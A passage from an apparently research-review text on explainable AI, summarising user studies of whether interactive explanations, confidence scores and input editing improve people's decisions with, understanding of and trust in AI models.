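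The pattern was similar for people with AI help. Their accuracy gain was closer to zero on out-of-distribution cases in nearly every condition, but no group achieved complementary performance. The gain was significantly negative in every condition on in-distribution cases in all tasks and on out-of-distribution biographies. A few conditions had a small positive gain on younger defendants, but none of these gains was significant. One was in the None/None condition in ICPSR, where people had no AI help and did slightly better than the model.

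Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that people recognise the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. In ICPSR, people agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often for younger defendants than for older ones, and the researchers suggest that people may be better at spotting obvious AI mistakes there. But the same difference appeared in the None/None group (p < 0.001), who never saw a prediction, so at least part of it must come from the cases themselves.

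More likely, people and the model made similar mistakes about older defendants and different mistakes about younger ones. A model with no training data on people under 25 can only extend the pattern it learned from older defendants. For example, the invented model from the start of this reference would add half a point towards "will violate" for a 20-year-old compared with a 30-year-old, whether or not the trend continues at that age.

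In BIOS, the gap shrank instead because people agreed with more of the correct predictions on short biographies than on long ones. Liu and colleagues think longer texts may make people more confident in their own answers, so they overrule the AI when it is right.

### Is similar skill enough?

Bansal and colleagues proposed that people and AI need similar skill to achieve complementary performance. They noticed that in earlier studies of explanations, the AI was usually more accurate than the people it advised. When an AI is much better than a person, it leaves few mistakes for the person to correct, and the person may get those cases wrong too. Following the AI every time may then be best.

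Bansal and colleagues measured how well people did alone, then picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate. On beer reviews, for example, people working alone judged 82% correctly and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% correctly. Those who were also given an explanation, in the form of the words that most influenced the AI's answer, did no better, at 88%.

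The same study also tested an adaptive explanation, which argued for the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high and added a counter-argument when it was low. This made people agree less with uncertain predictions but did not significantly raise accuracy. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations written by language models increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, and hardly changed accuracy.

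Liu and colleagues' results suggest that similar skill between people and the AI is not enough for complementary performance. The gap between people and the AI was about 7 percentage points on the law school questions. It was 7.5 and 5.5 points for the in-distribution defendants and less than 2 points for the out-of-distribution ones, yet nobody achieved complementary performance on either kind of defendant.

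Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, provide a framework that helps to explain why. They classify each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are right. If the person always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, it follows from the definitions that

accuracy gain = share of cases where the person is right and overrules a wrong AI − share of cases where the person is wrong and overrules a correct AI

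People with AI help outperform the AI alone only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce. They outperform people working alone only if the AI corrects more of their errors than it causes. Both conditions depend on which cases the person and the AI each get wrong, which cannot be determined from their overall accuracy.

The ICPSR results show how much this can matter. On older defendants, people agreed with wrong predictions at least about as often as with correct ones. If this also holds for people working alone, their accuracy of about 61% implies that they gave the same answer as the model in roughly 80% of cases. The table compares this with a situation in which people and AI are just as accurate but make their errors independently:

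| Out of 100 older defendants | Similar errors, as in ICPSR | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 42 |
| Only the AI right | 14 | 26 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 13 |
| Most that a perfect choice between them could get right | 75 | 87 |

In both columns, the person gets 61 cases right and the AI 68. With similar errors, the person could correct the AI in only seven cases. To beat the AI, someone who corrected all seven would still have to follow it on at least eight of the 14 cases where only the AI is right, without knowing which cases are which. With independent errors, the person could correct the AI in 19 cases. An explanation that helped people choose between the two answers could therefore help them correct the AI more than twice as often, although the gap in skill is the same.

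Bansal and colleagues also note that even a much less accurate partner can be valuable if its errors are independent. They found fewer signs of this potential in their book reviews, where the AI's advice helped less. In their seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can prevent complementary performance by making people less likely to correct the AI.

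The two experiments differ in other ways that may matter. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence and told participants after every case whether they had been right. In the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which participants could not earn just by copying the AI, because it was right only 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues showed the AI's label without a confidence score and revealed the correct answers only during training. People who judged defendants therefore had less information about when to doubt the AI and little chance to learn when to doubt it as they went along.

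*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that confidence scores can improve people's decisions. Its AIs were all 66% accurate, but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that an AI is more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising this chance by ten percentage points improved people's accuracy with AI help by about two points, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone. Sliders and highlights don't directly show people how confident the AI is.

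### How strong is the null result?

A non-significant result can mean that interactivity has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Liu and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of detecting a small effect (f = 0.1, meaning that group averages vary a tenth as much as people within each group) at a significance level of 0.01. A rough calculation for an ordinary comparison of six groups, with 1,296 people in total, gives a chance nearer 60%. Their figure may refer to a different test, but the experiment probably had less than a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small.

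The comparisons between two conditions were even less sensitive. Each person judged only ten cases of each kind. By a rough calculation, two groups of 216 people had to differ by about five percentage points to reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was equivalent to about one point. This experiment would almost certainly have missed a benefit of that size from making an explanation interactive, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of the three tasks.

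It is also unclear whether the result applies to professionals. Liu and colleagues accept that crowd workers don't represent judges, but point out that these workers still beat chance, and that crowd workers with similar accuracy on the law school questions achieved complementary performance. That makes them reasonable participants for a first test, but it doesn't show that judges would respond to the controls in the same way. A judge might know why people facing violent charges tend to comply with the terms of release, and could use the display to check whether the model had accounted for a defendant's circumstances.

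*AutoAnalysis* gives some support to this concern. In its studies of generative AI, crowd workers benefited less from AI help than other participants did (p < 0.001). The finding is exploratory, because experiments with crowd workers also differ from other experiments in their tasks and designs. And it concerns AI help in general, which could benefit professionals more even if interactivity made no difference to them.

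Using linear models probably put interactive explanations at a disadvantage. In a linear model, a given change to a feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so what-if editing adds little to signed highlights. In a more complex model, the effect of a defendant's age could depend on the type of offence. A person might discover this by editing both features, but could not see it in a fixed set of colours. However, Liu and colleagues chose linear models because they are easier to explain, and expect people to have even more trouble understanding complex ones.

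People also had little time to learn. The training phase originally had ten examples, but the researchers cut it to six defendants or five biographies after crowd workers in a trial run complained that the experiment took too long. More practice with the controls might have helped, but editing can't replace real examples, because a person who generates dozens of predictions for imaginary defendants still has only six true outcomes to learn from.

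Participants could also ignore the controls, although the interface reminded them how many cases they had used the controls on. The experiment therefore measured the effect of offering interactive explanations. The effect on people who use them thoroughly could be larger. Comparing participants who used the controls a lot with the rest would not settle this, because those participants may be more careful in general.

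### Later comparisons

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) dealt with two of these objections in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* by testing machine learning experts with a more complex model. The model identified birds by dividing a photograph into a grid of 49 patches and comparing them with patches from similar photographs in its training data. The static explanation showed five photographs of the predicted species and marked the patches that matched best.

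In the interactive version, people could also choose which patches the model should use, and then see its new prediction and explanation. In one example, the model mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only patches of the bird's body. When the user added the beak, the model identified the bird correctly. People had to decide whether the model's original prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong, so a person who accepted all of them or rejected all of them would have scored 50%.

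Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made about 1,400 decisions:

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Original prediction correct | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Original prediction wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The difference of 0.9 percentage points was not significant. People with the interactive version used the controls about twice per photograph on average, so the result doesn't come from everyone ignoring them. They were also no better than people with the static version at rejecting wrong predictions, where an interactive explanation should help most.

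This study was much less precise than the one by Liu and colleagues. Calculated roughly from the reported variation, its margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider because some people contributed several sets of 20 decisions. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or some harm.

A closer look at the interactive group shows how editing could both help and mislead. The figures are the share of cases in which people correctly accepted or rejected the original prediction:

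| Original prediction | What the model did after the user's changes | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept its prediction | 90.8% |
| Correct | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Kept its prediction | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the correct one | 65.4% |

People seem to have trusted a prediction more if it stayed the same after their changes. This helped when the prediction was right, but when a wrong prediction stayed the same, people caught the error only about half the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controls might be more useful for cluttered scenes, because most of the birds were clearly visible and the model was already using the right part of the image. They also note that the model sometimes got the species wrong whichever part of the image people selected.

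Other forms of interaction may suit people better than editing. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared explanations of image recognition. Participants found what-if editing overwhelming and preferred a simpler design that let them lay the explanation over the image, although some used editing to clear up confusion about the static version.

The content of an explanation may also matter more than whether it is interactive. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), example-based explanations helped people achieve complementary performance, while feature-based ones made them rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. The interactive displays of Liu and colleagues were feature-based, since every control let people explore the model's features and weights.

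Interactive formats have done better when people had to check an argument. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact step where a language model's reasoning went wrong 85.2% of the time with one interactive format and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. They could judge each step directly, whereas someone predicting a defendant's behaviour can't check the answer until the court date.

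## Why do people find interactive explanations useful when their decisions do not improve?

People judging defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiment rated interactive help as more useful than static help, although it did not make their decisions more accurate. The most plausible explanation is that the interactive controls made them feel they understood the AI better, and they had no way to tell whether their decisions were right. They may also have hardly used the controls, paid attention to the wrong features, or overridden the AI on intuition, which could explain why their decisions did not improve but not why they rated interactive help higher.

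### What people rated as useful

After their 20 decisions, participants said whether they had found the training and the real-time assistance useful. Liu and colleagues compared these answers across the three conditions with AI help in both phases. In the condition names below, the first word again refers to the help during training and the second to the help during decisions.

| Share of people who found the help useful | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
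|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time assistance: Interactive/Interactive compared with Static/Static | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Real-time assistance: Interactive/Interactive compared with Interactive/Static | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Real-time assistance: Interactive/Static compared with Static/Static | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
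| Training: Interactive/Interactive compared with Static/Static | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |

People rated interactive explanations as more useful than static ones only in the two recidivism tasks, where no form of AI help had a detectable effect on accuracy. In the biography task, real-time assistance made people more accurate, but they rated the interactive and static versions about the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls made recidivism prediction seem easier, because most people have no experience of it.

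The ratings also depended on what people had practised with. In the COMPAS task, the Interactive/Static and Static/Static groups saw the same static display while deciding, but the group that had practised with interactive controls was more likely to call it useful. Practice with the controls may have made the static display easier to read, or people who enjoyed the controls may have rated everything else more favourably.

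Participants had little basis for judging whether the help worked, because they did not learn the correct answers during the prediction phase and each saw only one version of the help. The wording of the usefulness question is also unclear, because the survey form printed in the paper has a question about whether AI assistance influenced people's decisions but none about whether it was useful.

### Do people use the controls?

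People's decisions may not have improved because they ignored the controls or didn't know what to try. Liu and colleagues saw signs of both in their pilot study. Fifteen students from the University of Colorado Boulder thought aloud on video calls as they made decisions about defendants and biographies. Each student used the interactive display for one task and the static display for the other.

The students either used the controls only when prompted or played with them so much that the session ran long. Some thought the controls added little to the highlights. One student understood how the controls worked but not what to do with them, and asked for examples. In response, the researchers added an animated video of someone using the controls and a counter that showed people how many cases they had used the controls on.

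One student found the controls helpful but used them only in the first few examples, to see where the AI's prediction changed: "Once I get it in training, I don't need them when I predict." With a linear model, a few tries with each slider are enough.

It is unclear how much the crowd workers in the main experiment used the controls. They took longer in the interactive conditions, but the extra instructions may account for some of that time, and the paper does not relate people's accuracy to their use of the controls. Low use probably does not fully explain why decisions did not improve, since people in Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment used the controls and still did no better.

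Liu and colleagues propose that the software should suggest edits, since people may find it hard to think of informative ones. This would help if people don't know what to try, but not if they can't tell what the result of an edit means for their decision.

### Attention to the wrong features

The controls may also have drawn people's attention to features that predicted the outcome poorly. In the exit survey for the recidivism tasks, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues compared these with the three that correlated most strongly with what the defendants actually did.

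| | ICPSR | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest correlation with the outcome | Prior failure to appear, prior arrests, prior convictions | Prior crimes, age, race |
| Named more often by people with interactive explanations | Age, offence type | Race, sex |
| Named less often by people with interactive explanations | Prior convictions | Charge degree |

Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases, because people fixated more on demographic features, but they call this observation preliminary. The ICPSR results fit the idea fairly well, although people did not name race significantly more often in that task. In COMPAS, people named race more often and charge degree less often. Race was among the three strongest features and charge degree was not, so both changes brought people's choices closer to the data. Only the increase for sex moved them further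 away. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attention to race may be partly justified statistically, though it would still be a serious concern in a real court.

Correlation is also an imperfect standard because it is calculated for each feature separately, while prior arrests and prior convictions overlap. Someone who already takes arrests into account may learn more from a defendant's age than from the number of convictions.

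The two groups also differed in the share of members who had AI help while deciding. That share was half in the group without interactivity, which combined Static/None and Static/Static, and two thirds in the other group, which combined Interactive/None, Interactive/Static and Interactive/Interactive. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from seeing the AI's predictions rather than from interactivity.

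Finally, people may not report their reasons accurately. In the recorded pilot sessions, most students avoided mentioning race. A display that lists race in a menu next to offence type may make people more willing to mention race without making them rely on it more.

The evidence linking interactive explanations to worse decisions is even weaker. Liu and colleagues suspected that people with interactive explanations make more mistakes when they disagree with the AI. To test this in ICPSR, they compared two groups that had interactive training, one with interactive explanations while deciding (Interactive/Interactive) and one without explanations (Interactive/None). The first group disagreed with the AI less often and was wrong more often when it did, but the difference in errors was not significant. Because both groups had interactive training, the comparison could not have shown that interactive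 explanations are worse than static ones.

### Overriding the AI on intuition

In the pilot study, students tended to reject a prediction when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One thought a drug offence was too minor to count towards "will violate" and chose the opposite answer. Another thought it was wrong for violent offences to count towards compliance. Students also relied too heavily on patterns they had picked up from the AI. In the earlier examples, defendants with drug offences had also failed to appear, so one student predicted that a defendant with a drug offence but no failure to appear would comply.

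Valerie Chen and colleagues examined this kind of reasoning in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. They judged 16 cases without the AI, then again with its predictions while thinking aloud. In the second round, they also saw positive or negative scores for the features in half of the cases, and two similar cases from the training data in the other half, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI predicted 10 of the 16 cases correctly.

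Participants came to override the AI in three ways:

- They had a strong intuition about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn good money, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They disagreed with the explanation, for example because they thought it gave a feature too much weight.
- They saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as the AI having been wrong about both similar cases.

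Combining the counts for the two tasks shows how people's answers changed. Each cell gives the number of final answers that were right:

| AI's prediction | Person's answer when alone | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
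| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

With feature scores, people overrode a correct AI prediction in 16 cases. In ten of these, they had also been wrong when working alone. In the other six, they had been right alone but switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation. They also gave up 18 correct answers to follow a wrong prediction. Eight of these were in the income task. In five of the eight, participants said they had no strong intuition and deferred to the AI, and in the other three they found the explanation convincing.

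So besides overriding the AI when they shouldn't have, people also trusted their own intuition too little. The design of the feature scores may have contributed to this. One participant said the highlighted biographies encouraged people to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the text. The similar cases, by contrast, appeared separately, so people could form their own view first.

The numbers are small, and Valerie Chen and colleagues treat them as exploratory. The explanations were also static, so the study can't show whether what-if editing leads people to override the AI more often. Editing could mislead people or help them. Changing a defendant's offence from drugs to violence and seeing the predicted risk fall may convince a person that the AI is wrong when it is right. But a person who finds that a tiny change flips the prediction has a reason to doubt it. Static feature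 scores give a similar reason for doubt when the evidence for each answer is about equal, but only a few participants noticed this.

### Adding up the colours

People reason differently when they have little intuition to draw on. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied this in *CoAX* with tasks about wine quality, forest types and incomes. Participants saw five features of each case and had to predict the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

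In a first study, 20 students thought aloud. Everyone who saw signed scores eventually added them up, usually by looking at the longest bars or comparing the amounts of red and blue. This is direct evidence that people use this strategy, which could explain why signed highlights helped people with the hotel reviews.

Unsigned scores led to more varied reasoning. Some students worked out from earlier examples which answer each feature favoured, then added up the scores. Others focused on the features with the highest scores and tried to remember cases with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some got confused, ignored the explanation and relied on a few features they thought mattered in every case.

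Rawshan and colleagues then wrote a computer model of each strategy and fitted these models to the answers of 335 people in an online experiment. The models represent decisions as comparisons with remembered examples. The influence of an example depends on how much it differs from the new case (*d*) and how long ago the person saw it (*t*):

influence = e^(−αd) / √t

The number α determines how quickly influence falls as the difference grows. An example seen four times as long ago has half the influence, and one that is old enough has none. The model chooses the answer whose examples have the greatest total influence. Strategies differ in what they store and compare, such as all the scores or only the values of two features.

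When the display showed unsigned scores, 22% to 35% of people, depending on the dataset, answered as if they were ignoring the explanation, and 37% to 39% as if they were adding up scores. After signed scores were removed, 32% to 65% of the people who had trained with them seemed to keep estimating and adding them from memory, while the rest relied on a few features instead. Random guessing best fitted the answers of about 14% of participants. These figures depend on which strategies the researchers included, and all except random guessing came from the 20 students.

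This kind of reasoning may partly explain why people find explanations useful even when their decisions are no more accurate. Someone who adds up the coloured scores can anticipate the AI's answer, so they have some reason to feel that they understand it and to call the display useful. But neither the total nor what-if editing shows whether the AI's prediction is right.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

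People also tend to overestimate how well they understand an AI. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, and lower their estimates once they have to explain how the devices work. The psychologists called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests. For each request, an AI predicted the risk that the borrower would miss a payment, and red and blue shading showed which facts raised or lowered the risk. Participants could load new requests or invent one to see what the AI would predict.

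Forty people took part on video calls with a researcher, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. They repeatedly rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a researcher | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
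| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test consisted of eight questions about what the AI would predict. People with a researcher got 2.85 right on average and crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The explanations had raised the crowd workers' ratings of how well they understood the AI, but after they saw their results, those ratings fell below their initial level.

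People who worked with a researcher lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, as the theory predicts. Crowd workers did not lower theirs significantly until they saw their scores. They also spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8) and writing their own (6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9). Explaining something may expose gaps in understanding only if people put effort into it.

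A low score would discourage most people, so the final drop doesn't measure the size of the illusion precisely. The test was also difficult, because most questions required people to choose which of five ranges contained the AI's prediction, and the shading didn't make it obvious how the features affected each other. Chromik and colleagues had no group that saw only a static display, so their results can't show whether interaction makes the illusion stronger.

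Six participants who thought aloud showed that people can explore an AI freely and still overrate what they have learned. They were often better at finding things to try than the students in Liu and colleagues' pilot. When they noticed an unusually dark cell in the table, they would recreate that loan request and change one fact at a time. But some then remembered a rule that was too simple, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked another feature that also mattered.

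Later studies also found that people's sense of how well they understand an AI is a poor guide to how well they do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much of an explanation was correct. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although participants were much worse at predicting the AI's decisions. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their ability to predict the AI only when explanations were fully correct and participants predicted well, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate (0.21 to 0.33).

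Written explanations have the same problem. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested them with a system that answers questions about images, and found that people struggled to work out what the system could and couldn't do, even in a simple case. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a study with the opposite mismatch, in which showing people how a model works inside improved their measured understanding but not their sense of understanding.

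Interactive displays might produce a particularly strong illusion of understanding because they make it harder to notice what is missing. According to *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), people are most likely to misread an explanation when they struggle to see what it leaves out. A person who can change every feature of a defendant may feel that nothing is missing, even though the display doesn't show how often the AI is wrong about similar defendants. Nobody has yet tested this by giving static explanations to one group and interactive ones to another, then comparing how much each group overrates its understanding.

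### Trust ratings

The recent evidence that interactivity raises trust is thin. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) had people use a simulated loan system with one of four levels of explanation. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with the importance of each feature, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. But there were only 15 participants, or about four per level. The paper also gives the number of loan decisions as five in one place and 15 per AI system in another.

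Each participant used two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Sunny reports that people were more accepting of the less accurate system when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If larger studies confirm this, it would be a reason for caution, because people should trust a system less when it makes more mistakes.

Static explanations can raise trust too. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual displays and written text, and all three increased trust scores. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people reported more trust and better understanding when a language model's written explanation accompanied a chart about an AI's predictions. So a study that compares interactive explanations with no explanation can't show that interactivity raised trust.

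People don't always rate more interactive explanations as more useful. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with three chat interfaces. People rated the chat interfaces as slightly more useful than the dashboard, but the difference was not significant. Those who chatted with a language model were significantly worse than the other groups at identifying which features most influenced the AI's predictions.

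Correcting a system can make people think less of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who gave interactive feedback viewed changes in the system's accuracy more negatively than people who gave only yes-or-no feedback. An earlier study found that giving interactive feedback lowered trust and led people to underestimate the system's accuracy, whether or not the system was improving. The researchers think the effect may differ for more subjective tasks, where feedback can bring a system closer to a person's preferences. Giving feedback also differs from exploring an explanation because it draws attention to errors.

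People's ratings of the same system can also differ from one question to another. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations significantly increased how reliable people thought an AI was but did not significantly increase their trust in it. A single question about usefulness or trust may therefore miss part of what people think.

Self-reports are still the best evidence on whether people like a tool, find it confusing or would want to use it again. This matters because an explanation can't help people who refuse to open it. But a designer can't infer from self-reports that decisions improved, especially when people never learn whether they were right. Two more informative questions in Liu and colleagues' exit survey asked participants how many of the 20 cases they thought they and the AI had each got right. The paper does not report the answers, but comparing them with the real scores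 would show whether the controls made people overconfident in themselves or in the AI.

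## Does letting people edit the input improve their grasp of a model?

Editing the input can help people understand how a simple model behaves, but the best evidence comes from a single experiment with a university admissions algorithm. In a later experiment with fake hotel reviews, people could edit the reviews freely but still guessed the model's answers only slightly better than chance. Those who had practised with a list of the words that most influenced the model's answers became better at changing them.

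Researchers usually test how well people understand a model by showing them new cases and asking what the model will predict, or by asking them to change a case so that the prediction changes. People can do well on either test without knowing when the model is wrong.

### Exploring an admissions algorithm

A rejected applicant has no decision to make but may still want to know how the algorithm works. The European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of providing this information.

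The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. In the static versions, they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. Each version was either open, with a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision, or closed, with only the decision shown. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

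The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then took a 12-question quiz. Five questions asked what the algorithm would decide about new applicants, and four asked which change to an application would help most. The other three asked what would happen if an attribute with a hidden name increased. Hiding the name kept people from relying on common sense, such as the assumption that better grades help.

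| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, closed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, open | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, closed | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, open | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Every display except the static closed one was significantly better than the list of attributes. Cheng and colleagues report that interactive displays beat static ones by about two questions, but they seem to have counted the control group as static. Based on the scores in the table, the advantage is about 1.6 questions for interactivity and 0.7 for opening up the model. By a rough calculation, the first is still clearly significant and the second is barely significant.

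People in the interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer, so they may have learned more partly because they studied the algorithm for longer. A bigger concern is that people may have been able to look up answers during the quiz. The paper describes the time as time spent using the displays to answer the questions, which suggests that the displays were still available. If so, people with an interactive display could have entered the applicant from a question and read off the answer. They can't have done this consistently, or they would have scored much higher than 7.5, but the quiz may have measured looking things up as well as learning.

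Trust hardly differed between the groups. Some participants objected to an algorithm deciding admissions at all, and one was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". The bar charts raised quiz scores but not people's ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the charts made people more aware of how complicated the algorithm was.

### Predicting and fooling a fake-review detector

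Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) set a harder test with the Chicago hotel reviews in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Participants first guessed whether a model had classified a review as genuine or fake. They then saw the model's answer and confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence or change the answer. The answer and confidence updated after each edit. Participants had to preserve the reviewer's opinion of the hotel, so they could, for example, shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but not add that the staff were unfriendly.

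Each person worked through 20 training reviews, most of them with highlights that also updated after each edit, and 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had struggled to remember what they had learned until a separate test at the end. People could still edit the test reviews and see the model's confidence change, but they saw no highlights, so the test measured what they had learned from the explanations.

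The 173 participants were in seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with a linear classifier, with or without highlights based on its weights. The other five worked with BERT:

- One group had no explanation.
- One had highlights from LIME.
- One had highlights from integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral starting point to the actual review and adds up how strongly the model responds to each word.
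- One had highlights based on the weights of a linear "student" model, which the researchers had trained to imitate BERT.
- One had the student's highlights and a list of 40 words, the 20 that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

To train the student, Arora and colleagues had BERT classify about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, then fitted a linear model to BERT's predictions. The student's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of these reviews.

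| Model and explanation during training | Correct guesses of the model's answer | Confidence lowered in test (points) | Answers flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
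| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's answer to about 225 different texts. Even so, no group guessed more than about 60% of the answers correctly. The accuracy figures include guesses from the start of the experiment, which may hide some improvement.

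In the editing task, only the group with the word list clearly did better than the group without explanations. The student's weights alone also seemed to help, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. For the linear model, the three-point advantage in lowering confidence is doubtful because it is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text but only at the 10% level according to the results table. During training, people with the linear model's weights had flipped 36.7% of its answers, compared with 8.2% for people without them. The group with the weights made good use of the highlights while they could see them but seem to have remembered little.

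The two local methods, LIME and integrated gradients, explain one prediction at a time, and neither helped in the test. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Changing BERT's answers takes much less knowledge than predicting them, so people could learn to do the first without the second. Suppose a linear model adds up the weights of 100 words and gets 0.3, which means "fake". If "chicago" contributes 0.5 of that, a person who knows this one weight can delete the word and flip the answer. To predict the answer, they would also need a fair idea of the other 99 weights. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that people may learn a few associations without understanding how they combine. They cite a study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

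This may also be why editing worked better for the admissions algorithm. That algorithm used the same 15 attributes for every applicant, and most of them had an obvious meaning. The words in hotel reviews change from one review to the next, and few people know why "my" would suggest a fake review.

People made many edits and got immediate feedback, but this was not enough to make them good at predicting either model. Because all seven groups could edit, the experiment doesn't show how much people learned from editing itself.

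### Why a word list can teach more than highlights

Highlights cover only the words in the review on the screen. They can show people what to delete, but anyone who wants to add a word that BERT associates with genuine reviews has to remember one from elsewhere. The list gave people 20 words to add and 20 to avoid, chosen for having the largest weights. People used the list even in the test, when they could no longer see it, and about 18% of insertions and 17% of deletions involved words from it.

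Another drawback of local explanations is that they describe how the model behaves near one input. Each edit moves the text further from that input, and the next review may be very different. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) examined this problem with a function that had a general trend and small local wiggles. Explanations that followed the wiggles were accurate but hid the trend. People were best at predicting the output for changed inputs when the explanations conveyed the trend.

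People also tend to follow highlights whether or not they are good. In the fake-review experiment, when people had LIME, 67% of their first substitutions replaced a word from the 20% it highlighted most strongly. That was a higher share than with any other method, but changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

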